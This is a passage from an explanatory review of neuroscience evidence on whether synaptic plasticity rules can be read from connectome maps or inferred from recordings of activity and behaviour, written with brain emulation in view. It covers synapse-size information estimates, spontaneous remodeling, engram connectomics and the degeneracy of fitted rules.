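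Holler and colleagues tested one type of connection in one region, and *k* may be different elsewhere. Size also doesn't show how reliably a synapse releases neurotransmitter. Markram and colleagues had found that connections between layer 5 cells in the rat varied 20-fold in strength but that strength depended only weakly on the number of synapses. They attributed most of the variation to differences in release probability. However, the dye that marked the cells obscured the postsynaptic densities, so differences in their size may have caused some of the variation.

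Studies also disagree about how many sites a synapse has where vesicles release their contents. An earlier study of another connection in rat cortex concluded that each synapse has one, while Holler and colleagues estimated an average of at least 2.7. A synapse with one site either responds to a spike or fails, but a synapse with several can give responses of different sizes. An emulation that reproduced the average strength but had the wrong number of sites would have the wrong amount of noise.

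### What the microscope misses

In an ordinary electron micrograph, a silent synapse looks like any other synapse, usually a small one. The formula above would give it a positive strength, although it has almost no effect on a resting neuron. The micrograph also cannot show phosphate tags, or whether a synapse has receptors for dopamine or serotonin. A modeller would need to know about those receptors to predict which third factors can change the synapse.

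Moharana, Nemat and colleagues (2026), in *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses*, give an idea of how much chemistry a map might miss. They labelled synapses from CA3 onto the CA1 cells that had been active while mice learned to fear a box. Three days later they broke up the tissue, sorted the labelled synapses from the unlabelled ones and measured the proteins in each group. Sixty proteins were more abundant in the labelled group and 103 were less abundant. The spines on the labelled cells had also grown, so a map of synapse sizes would have shown part of the change. The comparison is rough because only about 46% of the particles in the sorted sample carried the label. The unlabelled group also came from the whole upper hippocampus, so some of the differences may be between types of synapse.

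Other kinds of microscopy can fill some of these gaps. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells, which lets an ordinary light microscope resolve much finer detail. They can also attach fluorescent labels to proteins, but they must decide in advance which ones to label.

### How finely synapses are graded

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size by comparing the pairs of synapses that one axon sometimes makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell. If activity determines size, the two should end up alike, and any difference between them measures the imprecision of the process.

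A reconstructed block of rat hippocampus, from area CA1, measured only 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres and contained ten pairs of spines in which one axon contacted the same dendrite twice. Tissue from two more animals brought the total to 17 pairs. The volumes of the two spine heads in a pair typically varied by 8.3% around their average. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the volumes varied by 39%, and the spines matched no better than spines paired at random.

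The largest spine head in the block had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range could fit 26 distinct sizes, each about 18% larger than the one before, if each size varied by 8.3% and an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Since log<sub>2</sub> 26 = 4.7, a synapse could hold 4.7 bits. At that precision, the strengths of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would fill about 590 terabytes, less than a tenth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a level 4 emulation.

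Later estimates are lower:

| Source | Tissue | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | The same block | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Published spine volumes and areas from several mammals | About 5 to 11 | Mostly 2 to 3.5 |

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the spines into bins without assuming a 69% threshold. They also accounted for how many spines fell into each bin, since a size that few synapses have adds little capacity. Their result is based on ten pairs, and the standard error on the number of sizes is more than five. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, estimated the smallest meaningful difference in size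 from molecular fluctuations inside a spine instead of using pairs. Much of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from different assumptions about noise.

A synapse's storage capacity may also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that the number of distinguishable synaptic strengths grew after researchers induced LTP in the dentate gyrus of rats. Bits per synapse measure only how much a synapse could record, and a synapse's size may reflect things other than what the animal learned.

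### Change without a cause in the firing

Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) applied the pair method to living synapses in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*. They grew rat cortical neurons in a dish, attached a fluorescent tag to a postsynaptic density protein, and photographed the synapses every 30 to 60 minutes for days. This let them test whether two synapses from the same axon grew and shrank together.

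Synapses that shared an axon and a dendrite changed size a little alike. The researchers split some cultures into two halves joined by narrow channels so that the neurons would have different firing histories. When an axon from one half made two synapses on the same dendrite in the other, the changes in their sizes had an average correlation of 0.34 over two days, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For a synapse from that axon and a neighbour from a different axon, the correlation was 0.18. Measurement error did not explain the low figures, since the method gave a correlation of 0.78 when the researchers varied the laser to make a set of synapses brighten and dim in unison.

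Dvorkin and Ziv estimated that the firing history specific to a synapse accounted for about 40% of the change in size, and processes affecting the whole cell for about 10%. They attributed the remaining 50% to spontaneous change within each synapse. Such figures follow roughly from their correlations, which were 0.35 for the pairs and 0.08 for the comparison synapses when averaged by experiment. Dividing by the 0.78 ceiling gives 45% shared between the paired synapses and 10% shared with any neighbour, leaving about half unshared by the pair.

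The gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size over two days averaged 37% of its mean size, about as large as the change researchers see after inducing LTP. With all spikes blocked, the gap still averaged 23%. Neurons in a dish can behave differently from neurons in a brain, but Dvorkin and Ziv cite measurements in the cortex of adult mice in which synapse sizes fluctuated at least as much.

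Some of the 50% may not be spontaneous. Two synapses on one dendrite have different neighbours, and in the motor cortex experiments by Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, the activity of neighbouring synapses seemed to determine which apical synapses grew. The two synapses also fail to release neurotransmitter at different times. Changes from either cause would depend on activity that the two synapses did not share.

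Because synapses fluctuate in size, a scan gives a modeller only an imprecise measure of each one. A synapse that is 20% larger than its twin on the day of the scan may have been 20% smaller the day before.

### What matched pairs say about the rule

The pairs also test whether, under *F*, a synapse's change depends mainly on the firing of its two neurons. If so, two synapses between the same neurons should change in similar ways.

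Two synapses that start at different strengths and then go through the same activity end up the same size only if the rule also depends on their current strength. Suppose they start at 0.5 and 1.0. Under a rule that adds 0.01 at each joint firing, the gap between them is still 0.5 after 500 joint firings. Under a rule that adds one hundredth of the distance to a ceiling of 2.0, the gap falls to about 0.3 after 50 joint firings and to 0.003 after 500. Closely matched pairs are therefore evidence for rules that pull each synapse towards a target strength, such as Milstein's equation for BTSP, unless the two synapses were alike when they formed.

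Matched pairs would also constrain how long a synapse averages its input. Synapses release neurotransmitter unreliably, so two with the same history still receive different numbers of releases. If a spike causes a release with probability *p*, Bartol and colleagues calculate that bringing the variation down to CV (the standard deviation divided by the mean) takes this many spikes:

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × CV²)

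With *p* = 0.2 and CV = 0.083, *n* is about 580 spikes, or nearly ten minutes of firing at one spike a second. The real time should be longer, because this estimate counts only one source of randomness. Such a long time is hard to reconcile with BTSP, which can more than double the strength of the same kind of CA1 synapse within a few events. Both results could hold if the synapses in the reconstruction had settled over many such events.

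But it is uncertain how closely the pairs match. Dvorkin and Ziv took 124 pairs that also shared an axon and a dendrite from a published reconstruction of mouse cortex, and found a correlation of only 0.23 between the sizes of the postsynaptic densities. Bartol and colleagues had 17 pairs from hippocampus, and had excluded one axon terminal that contacted three spines of different sizes. Pairs may match less closely in cortex than in hippocampus, or 17 pairs may be too few to tell.

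Two larger reconstructions of mouse cortex gave results between these extremes. In 2019, Motta and colleagues reconstructed about 500,000 cubic micrometres of layer 4, the main layer that receives signals from the senses. They reasoned that if LTP had pushed a connection with two synapses to its limit, both synapses should be large and similar in size. They looked for more such pairs than random pairing would produce. Pairs can be alike for other reasons, so the excess gave only an upper limit on the share of connections that saturated LTP could have shaped, and that limit was a minority of them.

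In 2022, Dorkenwald and colleagues examined synapses between pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 of the mouse visual cortex. They found that synapse size was well described as the sum of a two-state component, small or large, and continuous variation around each state. When two neurons shared two synapses, the states of those synapses were strongly correlated, but their continuous variations were uncorrelated.

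A Hebbian rule might flip synapses between two states, as in Graupner and Brunel's calcium model, while spontaneous fluctuation produces the rest of the variation. This could explain why pairs of synapses between the same two neurons match only roughly. A layer 2/3 synapse would then record about one bit of its two neurons' shared history, far less than 4.7 bits. An emulation could perhaps store each synapse's state and randomize the rest, but this would be risky because the remaining variation might record activity in the surrounding dendrite, which two synapses in different places would not share. Dorkenwald and colleagues saw the two-state pattern only when they restricted the analysis to connections between one type of cell, so it may not hold for others.

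### Rules from the pattern of connections

A map also shows which neurons connect to which, and some rules predict particular patterns of connection. Suppose neuron A usually fires 10 ms before neuron B. The pair-based STDP rule strengthens the synapse from A to B and weakens the one from B to A, which in time leaves a one-way connection. A symmetric rule strengthens a synapse whenever the two neurons fire close together, in either order, so both synapses grow. Pairs of neurons that connect in both directions would therefore seem to be evidence against the pair-based rule.

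Two-way connections are still compatible with STDP. In slices of visual cortex, fast firing strengthens synapses whichever neuron fires first, and the triplet and voltage rules reproduce this. A two-way connection could therefore result from a symmetric rule, or from an asymmetric one in neurons that fired fast. To tell which, a modeller needs the firing rates, which the map does not contain.

In *A family of synaptic plasticity rules shapes triplet motifs in recurrent networks*, Cusseddu, Festa and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to groups of three neurons. Such a group can be wired, for example, in a chain, in a loop, or with one neuron feeding the other two, and some arrangements are more common in real tissue than expected by chance. The researchers worked out mathematically which arrangements each rule in a family of STDP rules can generate. No single rule generated them all,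 but combinations of rules did. This supports the evidence from single synapses that the brain uses several rules, though it doesn't show which neurons use which rule. Genes and the shapes of neurons also influence which neurons connect.

The largest test of "fire together, wire together" came in 2025 from the MICrONS project, which mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Before preserving the brain, the researchers had recorded how some 75,000 of its neurons responded to videos. Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and visual areas. To rule out the explanation that similar neurons are simply near each other, they compared connected pairs with pairs whose axon and dendrite ran close together without forming a synapse. Similarity in what the neurons responded to, such as a particular texture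 or orientation, still predicted connections, but similarity in where they responded in the visual field did not.

A Hebbian rule would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Neurons may respond alike because they are connected, or both their responses and their connections may come from early development. Similar patterns also emerged when Ding and colleagues trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, using a method that adjusts connections to reduce the network's errors and is not a Hebbian rule.

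*How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike* describes earlier work which found that, in mouse visual cortex, the few strongest connections joined the neurons with the most similar responses. In ferrets, a neuron's preference came instead from the combined weight of all its active synapses, and the strongest ones did not predict it. A modeller who assumed the mouse pattern when interpreting a map of a ferret's brain might misjudge what many neurons do.

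### Why many rules leave the same trace

Most of the cortex has many small synapses and a long tail of large ones. This distribution may not reveal a plasticity rule, because spontaneous change alone can produce it and hold it steady, as Rubinski and Ziv (2015) note in *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses*. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* followed individual synapses in a dish and found that large ones tended to shrink and small ones to grow, so that the overall distribution hardly changed.

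*Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* therefore treats a synapse's size *s* as a random process. In a model of this kind, each step multiplies the size by one random number, *a*, and adds another, *b*:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *a* *s*(*t*) + *b*

If *a* averages 0.95 and *b* averages 0.05, a synapse of size 3 shrinks on average to 2.90, and one of size 0.2 grows to 0.24. The average size settles at 1, but because *a* varies from step to step, a few synapses grow very large for a time. The equation thus gives a long-tailed distribution without any term for spikes. Even the mathematical form of that distribution is uncertain, since Karbowski and Urban could fit three different curves to the same measurements of human spines.

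The strength of a single synapse does not reveal the rule that produced it. Suppose a scan finds a strength of 1.5 at a synapse that started at 1.0. If the synapse gains 0.01 each time its two neurons fire together and nothing else changes it, they fired together 50 times. If it also loses 0.01 each time the sending neuron fires alone, they may have fired together 100 times while the sender fired alone 50 times. Both rules fit the scan, but they predict different strengths the next time the sender fires alone.

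*Systematic analysis of meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules reveals degeneracy and fragility* (Huehne et al., 2025) describes the same problem in whole networks. The researchers generated many STDP rules that kept simulated networks of spiking neurons stable, and compared the wiring that each produced. Distinct rules often led to very similar wiring, an example of degeneracy, so a modeller could not infer the rule from the final wiring. Some nearly identical rules led to very different wiring, which the researchers call fragility. A rule with a small error could therefore gradually rewire the copy into something quite unlike the original.

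### Engram cells under the microscope

Researchers can get more from a map if they know which cells took part in a particular experience. Uytiepo, Maximov and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned an association. About a week later, they reconstructed the connections from area CA3 of the hippocampus to CA1. The abstract appears in Carboncopies Foundation's *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025).

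Labelled CA3 cells showed no strong preference for connecting to labelled CA1 cells, although the rule that cells that fire together wire together predicts one. They expanded their connections through multisynaptic boutons, which are swellings of the axon that contact several spines at once. These boutons had not become more common, but each contacted more spines, whether or not the CA1 cells had been active during learning. Some individual synapses also grew, but only at particular inputs and within small areas.

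In plasticity-rule terms, the new contacts seem to depend on *pre* and hardly on *post*, while the growth of existing synapses is more selective. A model that applied one Hebbian formula to both would get the new contacts wrong. The result differs from Ryan and Tonegawa's finding that labelled cells in the dentate gyrus connected preferentially to labelled cells in CA3. But they studied an earlier stage of the hippocampus and measured connections by recording from cells a day after training, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

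Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) soon reported the opposite change in the same layer of CA1, in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*. Mice that had learned to fear a box 24 hours earlier had the same proportion of boutons contacting several spines as untrained mice, but each of those boutons contacted fewer spines. This was true at both three and 18 months of age.

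Martinez-Serra and colleagues suggest that both results are right. They propose that the brain first removes contacts, making the new memory specific, and then adds contacts to other cells over the following week as the memory becomes more general. No one has yet followed the same boutons through both stages. The evidence for the first stage is also thin, with three to five mice per group and a *p*-value of 0.032, and Martinez-Serra's team examined boutons in general, not those of labelled engram cells.

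The same group had found earlier that the synaptic basis of this memory changes with age. In young mice, learning depended on the strengthening of existing synapses. Old mice learned the task equally well, but their learning came with spines that received a second input. A modeller who applied the rule from young mice to an old brain might copy the wrong process.

### A prize for reading a memory

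The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth runs Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory or learned function from a static connectome. Its founding document (Brain Preservation Foundation, 2019) gives a mouse's learned fear of a sound as an example. It describes the existing evidence as "nowhere near sufficient" to prove that wiring and spine sizes hold memories, and cites timing memories in Purkinje cells as a possible exception.

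In a convincing attempt, one team might train ten mice to fear either a high or a low tone, chosen by coin toss for each mouse, and preserve their brains. A second team, not told which tone each mouse learned, would try to identify it by tracing the fibres that carry each tone to the amygdala and comparing the sizes of their synapses. Guessing would identify all ten tones correctly about once in 1,000 tries. The second team would need to know only that learning enlarges the synapses of the trained input, not the detailed plasticity rule.

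Decoding harder memories would require knowing more about the plasticity rule. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) calculates how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups carry about the patterns stored in an artificial memory network. The calculation is possible because the network stores its patterns by a known Hebbian rule, an assumption nobody can yet make about a real brain.

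The prize was still open in December 2025, when Middlebrooks (2025) released *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, a panel discussion among five specialists at that year's Society for Neuroscience meeting. According to Brain Inspired, the obstacles they discussed included proofreading, in which people check and correct a computer's tracing of each neuron, and the lack of agreement on what counts as a non-trivial memory. The maps are also small. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* calls large-scale mapping of the hippocampus "still in its infancy", and one of the bigger blocks of CA1 is only 0.143 mm thick.

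Aspirational Neuroscience also gives smaller prizes for work that brings decoding closer. The Shiu model of the fly was among the 2025 nominees, according to INB's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (2025). The model predicts innate responses to taste and touch from a connectome, a step towards reading out learned responses.

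## Can the rules be worked out from recordings of activity and behaviour?

A preserved brain shows its synapses at only one moment, but electrodes and microscopes can follow the firing of hundreds or thousands of neurons in a living animal as it learns. These recordings rarely show the strengths of the synapses between those neurons, and imaging experiments like the one in mouse motor cortex cover only a small fraction of each cell's synapses. A modeller therefore has to infer the plasticity rule from changes in firing, or even from changes in the animal's behaviour.

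### Working backwards through a network

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, set out the problem for a simple network, in which input neurons with activity *x* connect to output neurons with activity *y*:

*y*(*t*) = *S*(*W*(*t*) *x*(*t*))

Δ*w* = *F*(*x*, *y*, *w*, *m*)

*W*(*t*) is the table of all the strengths at time *t*, *S* is a curve that keeps the output between 0 and 1, and *m* is a reward signal that reaches every synapse. The experimenter knows the inputs and records either some of the outputs or only the animal's choices, but does not measure the strengths, which appear in both equations. The task is to find an *F* that would make the network produce the same recording from the same inputs.

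Linderman, Stock and Adams (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Synaptic Plasticity with Neural Spike Train Data*, point out that *N* neurons have *N*² possible connections, each with a strength that may vary over time, while a recording contains only *N* spike trains. For 1,000 neurons, a million unknown histories must be inferred from 1,000 spike trains. Assuming that every synapse follows the same rule *F* makes the problem manageable, because the history of each strength then follows from its starting value and the firing of the neurons. The modeller has to find only the starting values and the few constants in *F*. However, this method can only find rules that the modeller thought to allow.

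Firing also changes for reasons unrelated to plasticity. For example, an animal may pay less attention towards the end of a session, and a method that treats every change in firing as the result of synaptic change will produce a rule that partly reflects the drop in attention.

### New and familiar pictures

In 2015, Lim and colleagues inferred part of a rule from firing rates alone. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region that helps to recognise objects. In each session of one experiment, a monkey saw 125 new pictures and 125 familiar ones, and the researchers took each neuron's average response between 75 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Brunel, one of the team, reported in the talk *Dynamics of neural networks with learning rules inferred from data* that most neurons responded less on average to familiar pictures than to new ones, but that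 their strongest responses were to familiar pictures.

Senn and Sacramento (2015), in *Backward reasoning the formation rules*, explain how the method gets from these responses to a rule:

1. Match the responses by rank. Suppose a rate of 20 spikes a second is higher than 80% of the responses to new pictures, and a rate of 15 is higher than 80% of the responses to familiar ones. If learning doesn't change the order of the responses, it must have turned 20 into 15.
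2. Convert firing rates into input currents. This requires a curve that relates the two, which Lim and colleagues derived by assuming that the inputs evoked by new pictures follow a bell curve.
3. Attribute the change in input to the synapses between excitatory neurons, after correcting for the fact that these neurons also excite one another.

The resulting rule has the form:

Δ*w* = *A*(*y* − *θ*) × (*x* − average *x*)

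The curve *A* is negative when the receiving neuron fires below its threshold *θ* and positive above it. The threshold was higher in neurons with higher and more variable firing rates. This is close to the BCM rule. In a simulated network, the rule Lim and colleagues inferred reproduced the changes in both excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

However, the recordings support only the first bracket, the receiving neuron's part. Brunel's slides list the sending neuron's part as undetermined, except that it must average zero and tend to be larger for neurons that fire faster. Lim and colleagues subtracted the average rate to keep the total strength of each neuron's inputs constant. Without a correction like this, the rule would have kept lowering the network's firing. The method also assumes that today's familiar pictures, when they were new, evoked the same range of responses as today's new pictures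 do.

Comparing responses before and after learning also reveals little about what happens during learning. Senn and Sacramento note that such a comparison cannot show whether the threshold slides during learning, and suggest also recording responses to partly familiar pictures. The time course of each response can help too. Lim (2019), in *Mechanisms underlying sharpening of visual response dynamics with familiarity*, used it to separate changes in the connections within the region from changes in the connections that bring signals into it.

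Plasticity also seemed stronger, and tended more towards strengthening synapses, when the monkeys had to report subtle changes in brightness than when they only watched. A rule fitted to passive viewing would therefore underestimate how much the same synapses change when the animal is paying attention.

### Spike trains

Linderman and colleagues tried to recover a rule from the times of individual spikes. In their statistical model, a neuron's chance of firing at any moment depends on a background rate and on recent spikes from other neurons, each weighted by a strength that changes according to a plasticity rule. An algorithm starts with many guesses about how the strengths changed. It extends each guess by one time step using the rule, drops the guesses that predicted the next spikes badly, and copies those that predicted them well. Between passes through the recording, it adjusts the rule's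 constants.

They tested the method on simulated neurons, where they knew the true plasticity rule. In one test, a single synapse either stayed fixed, followed a standard STDP rule, or followed an STDP rule whose changes in strength shrink as the synapse nears a limit. The algorithm fitted each kind of model to 50 seconds of spikes and then predicted the next ten seconds. In each case, the model with the correct rule predicted best.

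The second round of tests used NEURON, a more realistic simulator of nerve cells. In a network of ten neurons with 28 excitatory synapses, the method almost perfectly identified which neurons were connected. A model with fixed strengths did worse, mainly because it missed synapses that weakened during the recording. But when Linderman and colleagues tested a single synapse again, they could not tell the two STDP rules apart, even though the correct one reproduced the history of the strength almost exactly. By the end of the 50 seconds, the synapse was so strong that nearly every spike in the sending neuron triggered one in the receiving neuron. Once the strength had reached its limit under both rules, further spikes could not distinguish them.

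The method was also slow. With ten neurons, each step took about 20 seconds, so running the 1,000 steps used for two neurons would have taken more than five hours for a one-minute recording. Computers are faster now, but the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons.

### Fitting a rule to a fly's choices

Mehta and colleagues write the unknown rule as a sum of simple terms:

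Δ*w* = Σ *c*<sub>αβγ</sub> *x*<sup>α</sup> *y*<sup>β</sup> *w*<sup>γ</sup>

Each exponent can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 terms, and the coefficients *c* set how much each term contributes. Oja's rule, *xy* − *wy*², is the case where *c*<sub>110</sub> is 1, *c*<sub>021</sub> is −1 and the other 25 are zero. The computer starts with trial values for the coefficients, simulates the network through the whole experiment and compares its output with the recording. It then calculates how a small change in each coefficient would change the mismatch, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the new values.

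On simulated recordings from a network that followed Oja's rule, the coefficients of the rule's two terms approached 1 and −1, and the others approached zero. The method still worked well with recordings from only half of the output neurons. When the recordings were both sparse and noisy, it wrongly attributed part of the effect to terms that are not in the rule.

The same approach can use behaviour alone. Mehta and colleagues simulated a small network, loosely based on the fly's learning centre, that accepted or rejected odours over 240 trials and received rewards at random with set probabilities. The fitting procedure saw the inputs, the rewards and the yes-or-no choices, but no firing and no strengths. They repeated this with several true rules. In the results below, *m* is the reward minus the expected reward, and a match of 1 would be perfect:

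| True rule | Choices explained by the fitted model | Match between fitted and true strengths (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*w* = *xm*² − 0.05*y* | 34% | 0.96 |
| Δ*w* = *xm* − 0.05*w* | 52% | 0.70 |
| Δ*w* = *xm* | 62% | 0.78 |
| Δ*w* = *xywm* − 0.05*m* | 84% | 0.41 |

The model that explained the choices best had the worst estimate of the synaptic strengths. Longer experiments did not fix this. For the rule Δ*w* = *xm*, increasing the number of trials from 240 to 1,920 raised the share of choices explained from 62% to 80%, but the match between estimated and actual strengths fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An emulation could therefore pass a test of behaviour even if its synapses changed in the wrong way.

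Mehta and colleagues then analysed an earlier experiment in which 18 real flies chose between two odours in a Y-shaped arena. The odds of a reward for each odour changed from one block of trials to the next. A rule containing only the input, the reward and their product predicted the choices about as well as an earlier analysis had. Adding a term for the synapse's current strength improved the fit (*p* = 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>), and its coefficient was negative, so the synapses tended to decay. Mehta and colleagues interpret this as active forgetting, somewhat slower than learning. Using reward relative to expectation instead of reward alone also improved the fit for most flies, but that result was less certain (*p* = 0.067).

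The earlier analysis could not have found the decay, because its statistical method could not include a dependence on *w*. The new analysis has a similar weakness, because only synaptic strengths can change in its model. If a fly's preference fades for another reason, such as a change in the excitability of its neurons, the fading will appear in the fitted rule as synaptic decay.

### Telling types of rule apart

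Sometimes it would be enough to know what kind of rule a circuit uses. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, asked which measurements would reveal this. They trained 1,056 artificial neural networks to recognise images or sounds, using four learning rules. Two were variants of backpropagation, the standard training method, which computes how much each connection contributed to an error. The other two send the error back through a separate set of connections, which is easier to imagine in a brain. They then trained another program to identify the rule from summary statistics, such as the average and spread of connection strengths or activity.

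The best classifier rarely misidentified the learning rule when it had complete data, and it also worked well on kinds of network that were not in its training data. When measurements were noisy and covered only a small sample of units, synaptic strengths became a poor guide to the rule, and activity was more reliable. Measurements spread across the whole of learning also worked better than the same number taken close together. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated at wide intervals during learning, might be enough to identify the rule.

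This is encouraging, but the classifier only had to choose among four rules, and it learned from examples labelled with the right answer, which nobody has for real brains. The four rules also leave out simple Hebbian learning, which fails to train networks of this kind, so the results do not show whether the method could separate, say, BTSP from STDP.

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes an experiment that needs no labelled examples. In a brain-machine interface, electrodes record from a monkey's motor cortex, and a decoder turns the activity into movements of a cursor on a screen. The experimenters write the decoder, so they know exactly how each neuron affects the cursor, which they could not know for an arm. They can also change the decoder overnight, so the monkey has to learn again.

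Portes and colleagues compare two ways the monkey's brain might learn to control the cursor. In supervised learning, the brain decides which synapses to change using the direction in which the cursor missed and an internal estimate of how each neuron moves the cursor. Just after a switch of decoder, that estimate is bound to be partly wrong, so learning pushes the activity in a skewed direction. In reinforcement learning, the brain tries small random variations and strengthens whatever led to more reward than usual. This needs no internal estimate, so each step is noisy but the average direction is right.

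They simulated both kinds of learning and compared the change in activity with the change each theory predicted. This identified the right kind as long as the internal estimate differed enough from the true decoder. If the simulated brain gradually corrected its estimate, the two kinds could be distinguished only early in learning. The method also failed in some conditions, for example when a network that used reinforcement learning received strong feedback about the cursor's position. A real monkey may use both kinds at once in different regions. Even a clear result would reveal only the class of the rule, while an emulation also needs the rule's constants.

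### Two rules that end in the same place

Linderman's saturated synapse is another instance of degeneracy, this time in recordings instead of wiring. A single synapse is enough to show how it arises. Let the input always be 1, so that the output *y* equals the strength *w*, and compare Oja's rule with an invented rival:

Oja's rule: Δ*w* = *η* *y*(1 − *yw*)

Rival rule: Δ*w* = 2*η* *y*(1 − *w*)

Under both rules, the strength stops changing when it reaches 1. The size of the next step depends on the present strength:

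| Present strength | Step under Oja's rule | Step under the rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099*η* | 0.180*η* |
| 0.5 | 0.375*η* | 0.500*η* |
| 0.9 | 0.171*η* | 0.180*η* |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a strength of 0.1, the rival's step is nearly twice as large as Oja's, but at 0.9 it is only 5% larger. With *η* at 0.01, if an experimenter records 100 trials starting from a strength of 0.1, the output ends at about 0.26 under Oja's rule and 0.45 under the rival, a difference that even a noisy recording would show. If the recording starts at 0.9, the output ends at about 0.985 under both. A researcher who began recording after the animal had mostly learned the task could therefore collect data for weeks without finding out which rule the synapse followed.

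The two rules are not equivalent, though. Suppose the experimenter waits until the strength has settled at 1, then adds a second input that is always active together with the first and whose synapse starts near zero. Under the rival rule, the original synapse stays at 1 and the new one grows to 1, so the output doubles to 2. Under Oja's rule, which keeps the sum of the squared strengths at 1, the new synapse grows at the expense of the old one until both are about 0.71, and the output settles at only 1.41. The rules are therefore easy to tell apart using data recorded after the second input is added, but not using data recorded before.

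Mehta and colleagues met a simpler version of the problem. If an input is always 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are always equal, and no amount of such data will show which of them belongs in the rule. They call this "sloppiness", and expect that with unlimited data the fitted rule would be unique. But that would require inputs that cover the relevant range, and animals often see only a narrow part of it.

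### Unlike rules with matching activity

Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024), in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, deliberately looked for degeneracy. They simulated a neuron with three inputs whose synapses followed Oja's rule, and recorded only its output as it learned. They then trained two artificial neural networks in competition. One served as the plasticity rule in a copy of the neuron, and the other was trained to distinguish the copy's output from the original's. Training continued until the second network could no longer distinguish them.

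The copy's output had the same statistics as the original's, but its synapses behaved quite differently. Under Oja's rule, synaptic strengths settle into the pattern along which the inputs vary most, but in the copy they never did. The copy's synapses also strengthened and weakened under different conditions. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the rule more information, such as the average strength of all the synapses, training led to yet other rules. The method did find Oja's rule when they restricted the search to rules of that form with two adjustable constants. So the modeller's assumptions about the rule influenced the answer as much as the data did.

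*eLife* published *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* with three reviews, and all three reviewers had reservations. Two objected that the training compared only the neuron's output and ignored which input had produced it. Many combinations of inputs and outputs give the same overall distribution of outputs, so it is no surprise that the rule remained uncertain. Experimenters often know the inputs, and using them might have singled out Oja's rule. One of these reviewers added that Oja's rule is a polynomial and that two different polynomials cannot agree everywhere, so in principle enough data would identify it. This reviewer thought the failure could be due to too little data, too flexible a rule or the training method.

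Given these objections, the result shows only that a flexible search on limited data can return a rule that fits well and is wrong. It doesn't show that the rules are indistinguishable in principle, and the worked example above suggests that they can usually be told apart.

Eve Marder's work on a small circuit that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters found that individual animals produce the same rhythm with different cellular properties. In the simulations, by contrast, the neuron had a single true rule, and the variety came only from the experimenter's uncertainty about it. If people's brains differed in their plasticity rules as crabs differ in their ion channels, a rule fitted to other brains might be wrong for the one being copied, even if the experiments were perfect.

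### Thousands of rules that work

Another approach is to search, without using recordings, for rules that keep a simulated network working at all. In 2023, Confavreux and colleagues searched millions of candidate rules for networks of spiking neurons and found thousands of combinations that gave plausible firing and stable strengths. *Memory by a thousand rules* (2025) extended the search to four rules acting together, one for each kind of connection among excitatory and inhibitory neurons. It reports thousands of sets of four, chosen only because they kept the network stable. Simple forms of memory, such as responding differently to something new, came almost automatically with stability. Further searching found sets that produced more complex effects, including replay.

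Most of the rules were unstable on their own. This is a problem for experiments that study one type of synapse at a time, because a rule that looks impossible in isolation may work well alongside three others. It also means that a network's stability and ability to recognise familiar things are weak evidence for the rule inside it. But stability is a loose requirement, and measurements from a particular circuit would rule out many of these sets. The search does not show that any brain uses any of these sets.

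Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, used a more biologically detailed model of the mouse's primary visual cortex. It has 17 types of neuron and therefore 289 (17 × 17) possible types of connection, each with its own constants. A rule could combine up to 25 terms built from the two neurons' spikes, the traces those spikes leave and a reward signal, and had more than 2,600 adjustable numbers in all. The search began with 4,000 candidate rules and ran for 150 generations, keeping and recombining the better rules each time. The researchers scored the rules on simplicity, on how realistic the network's firing was, and on how well the network detected when a picture changed.

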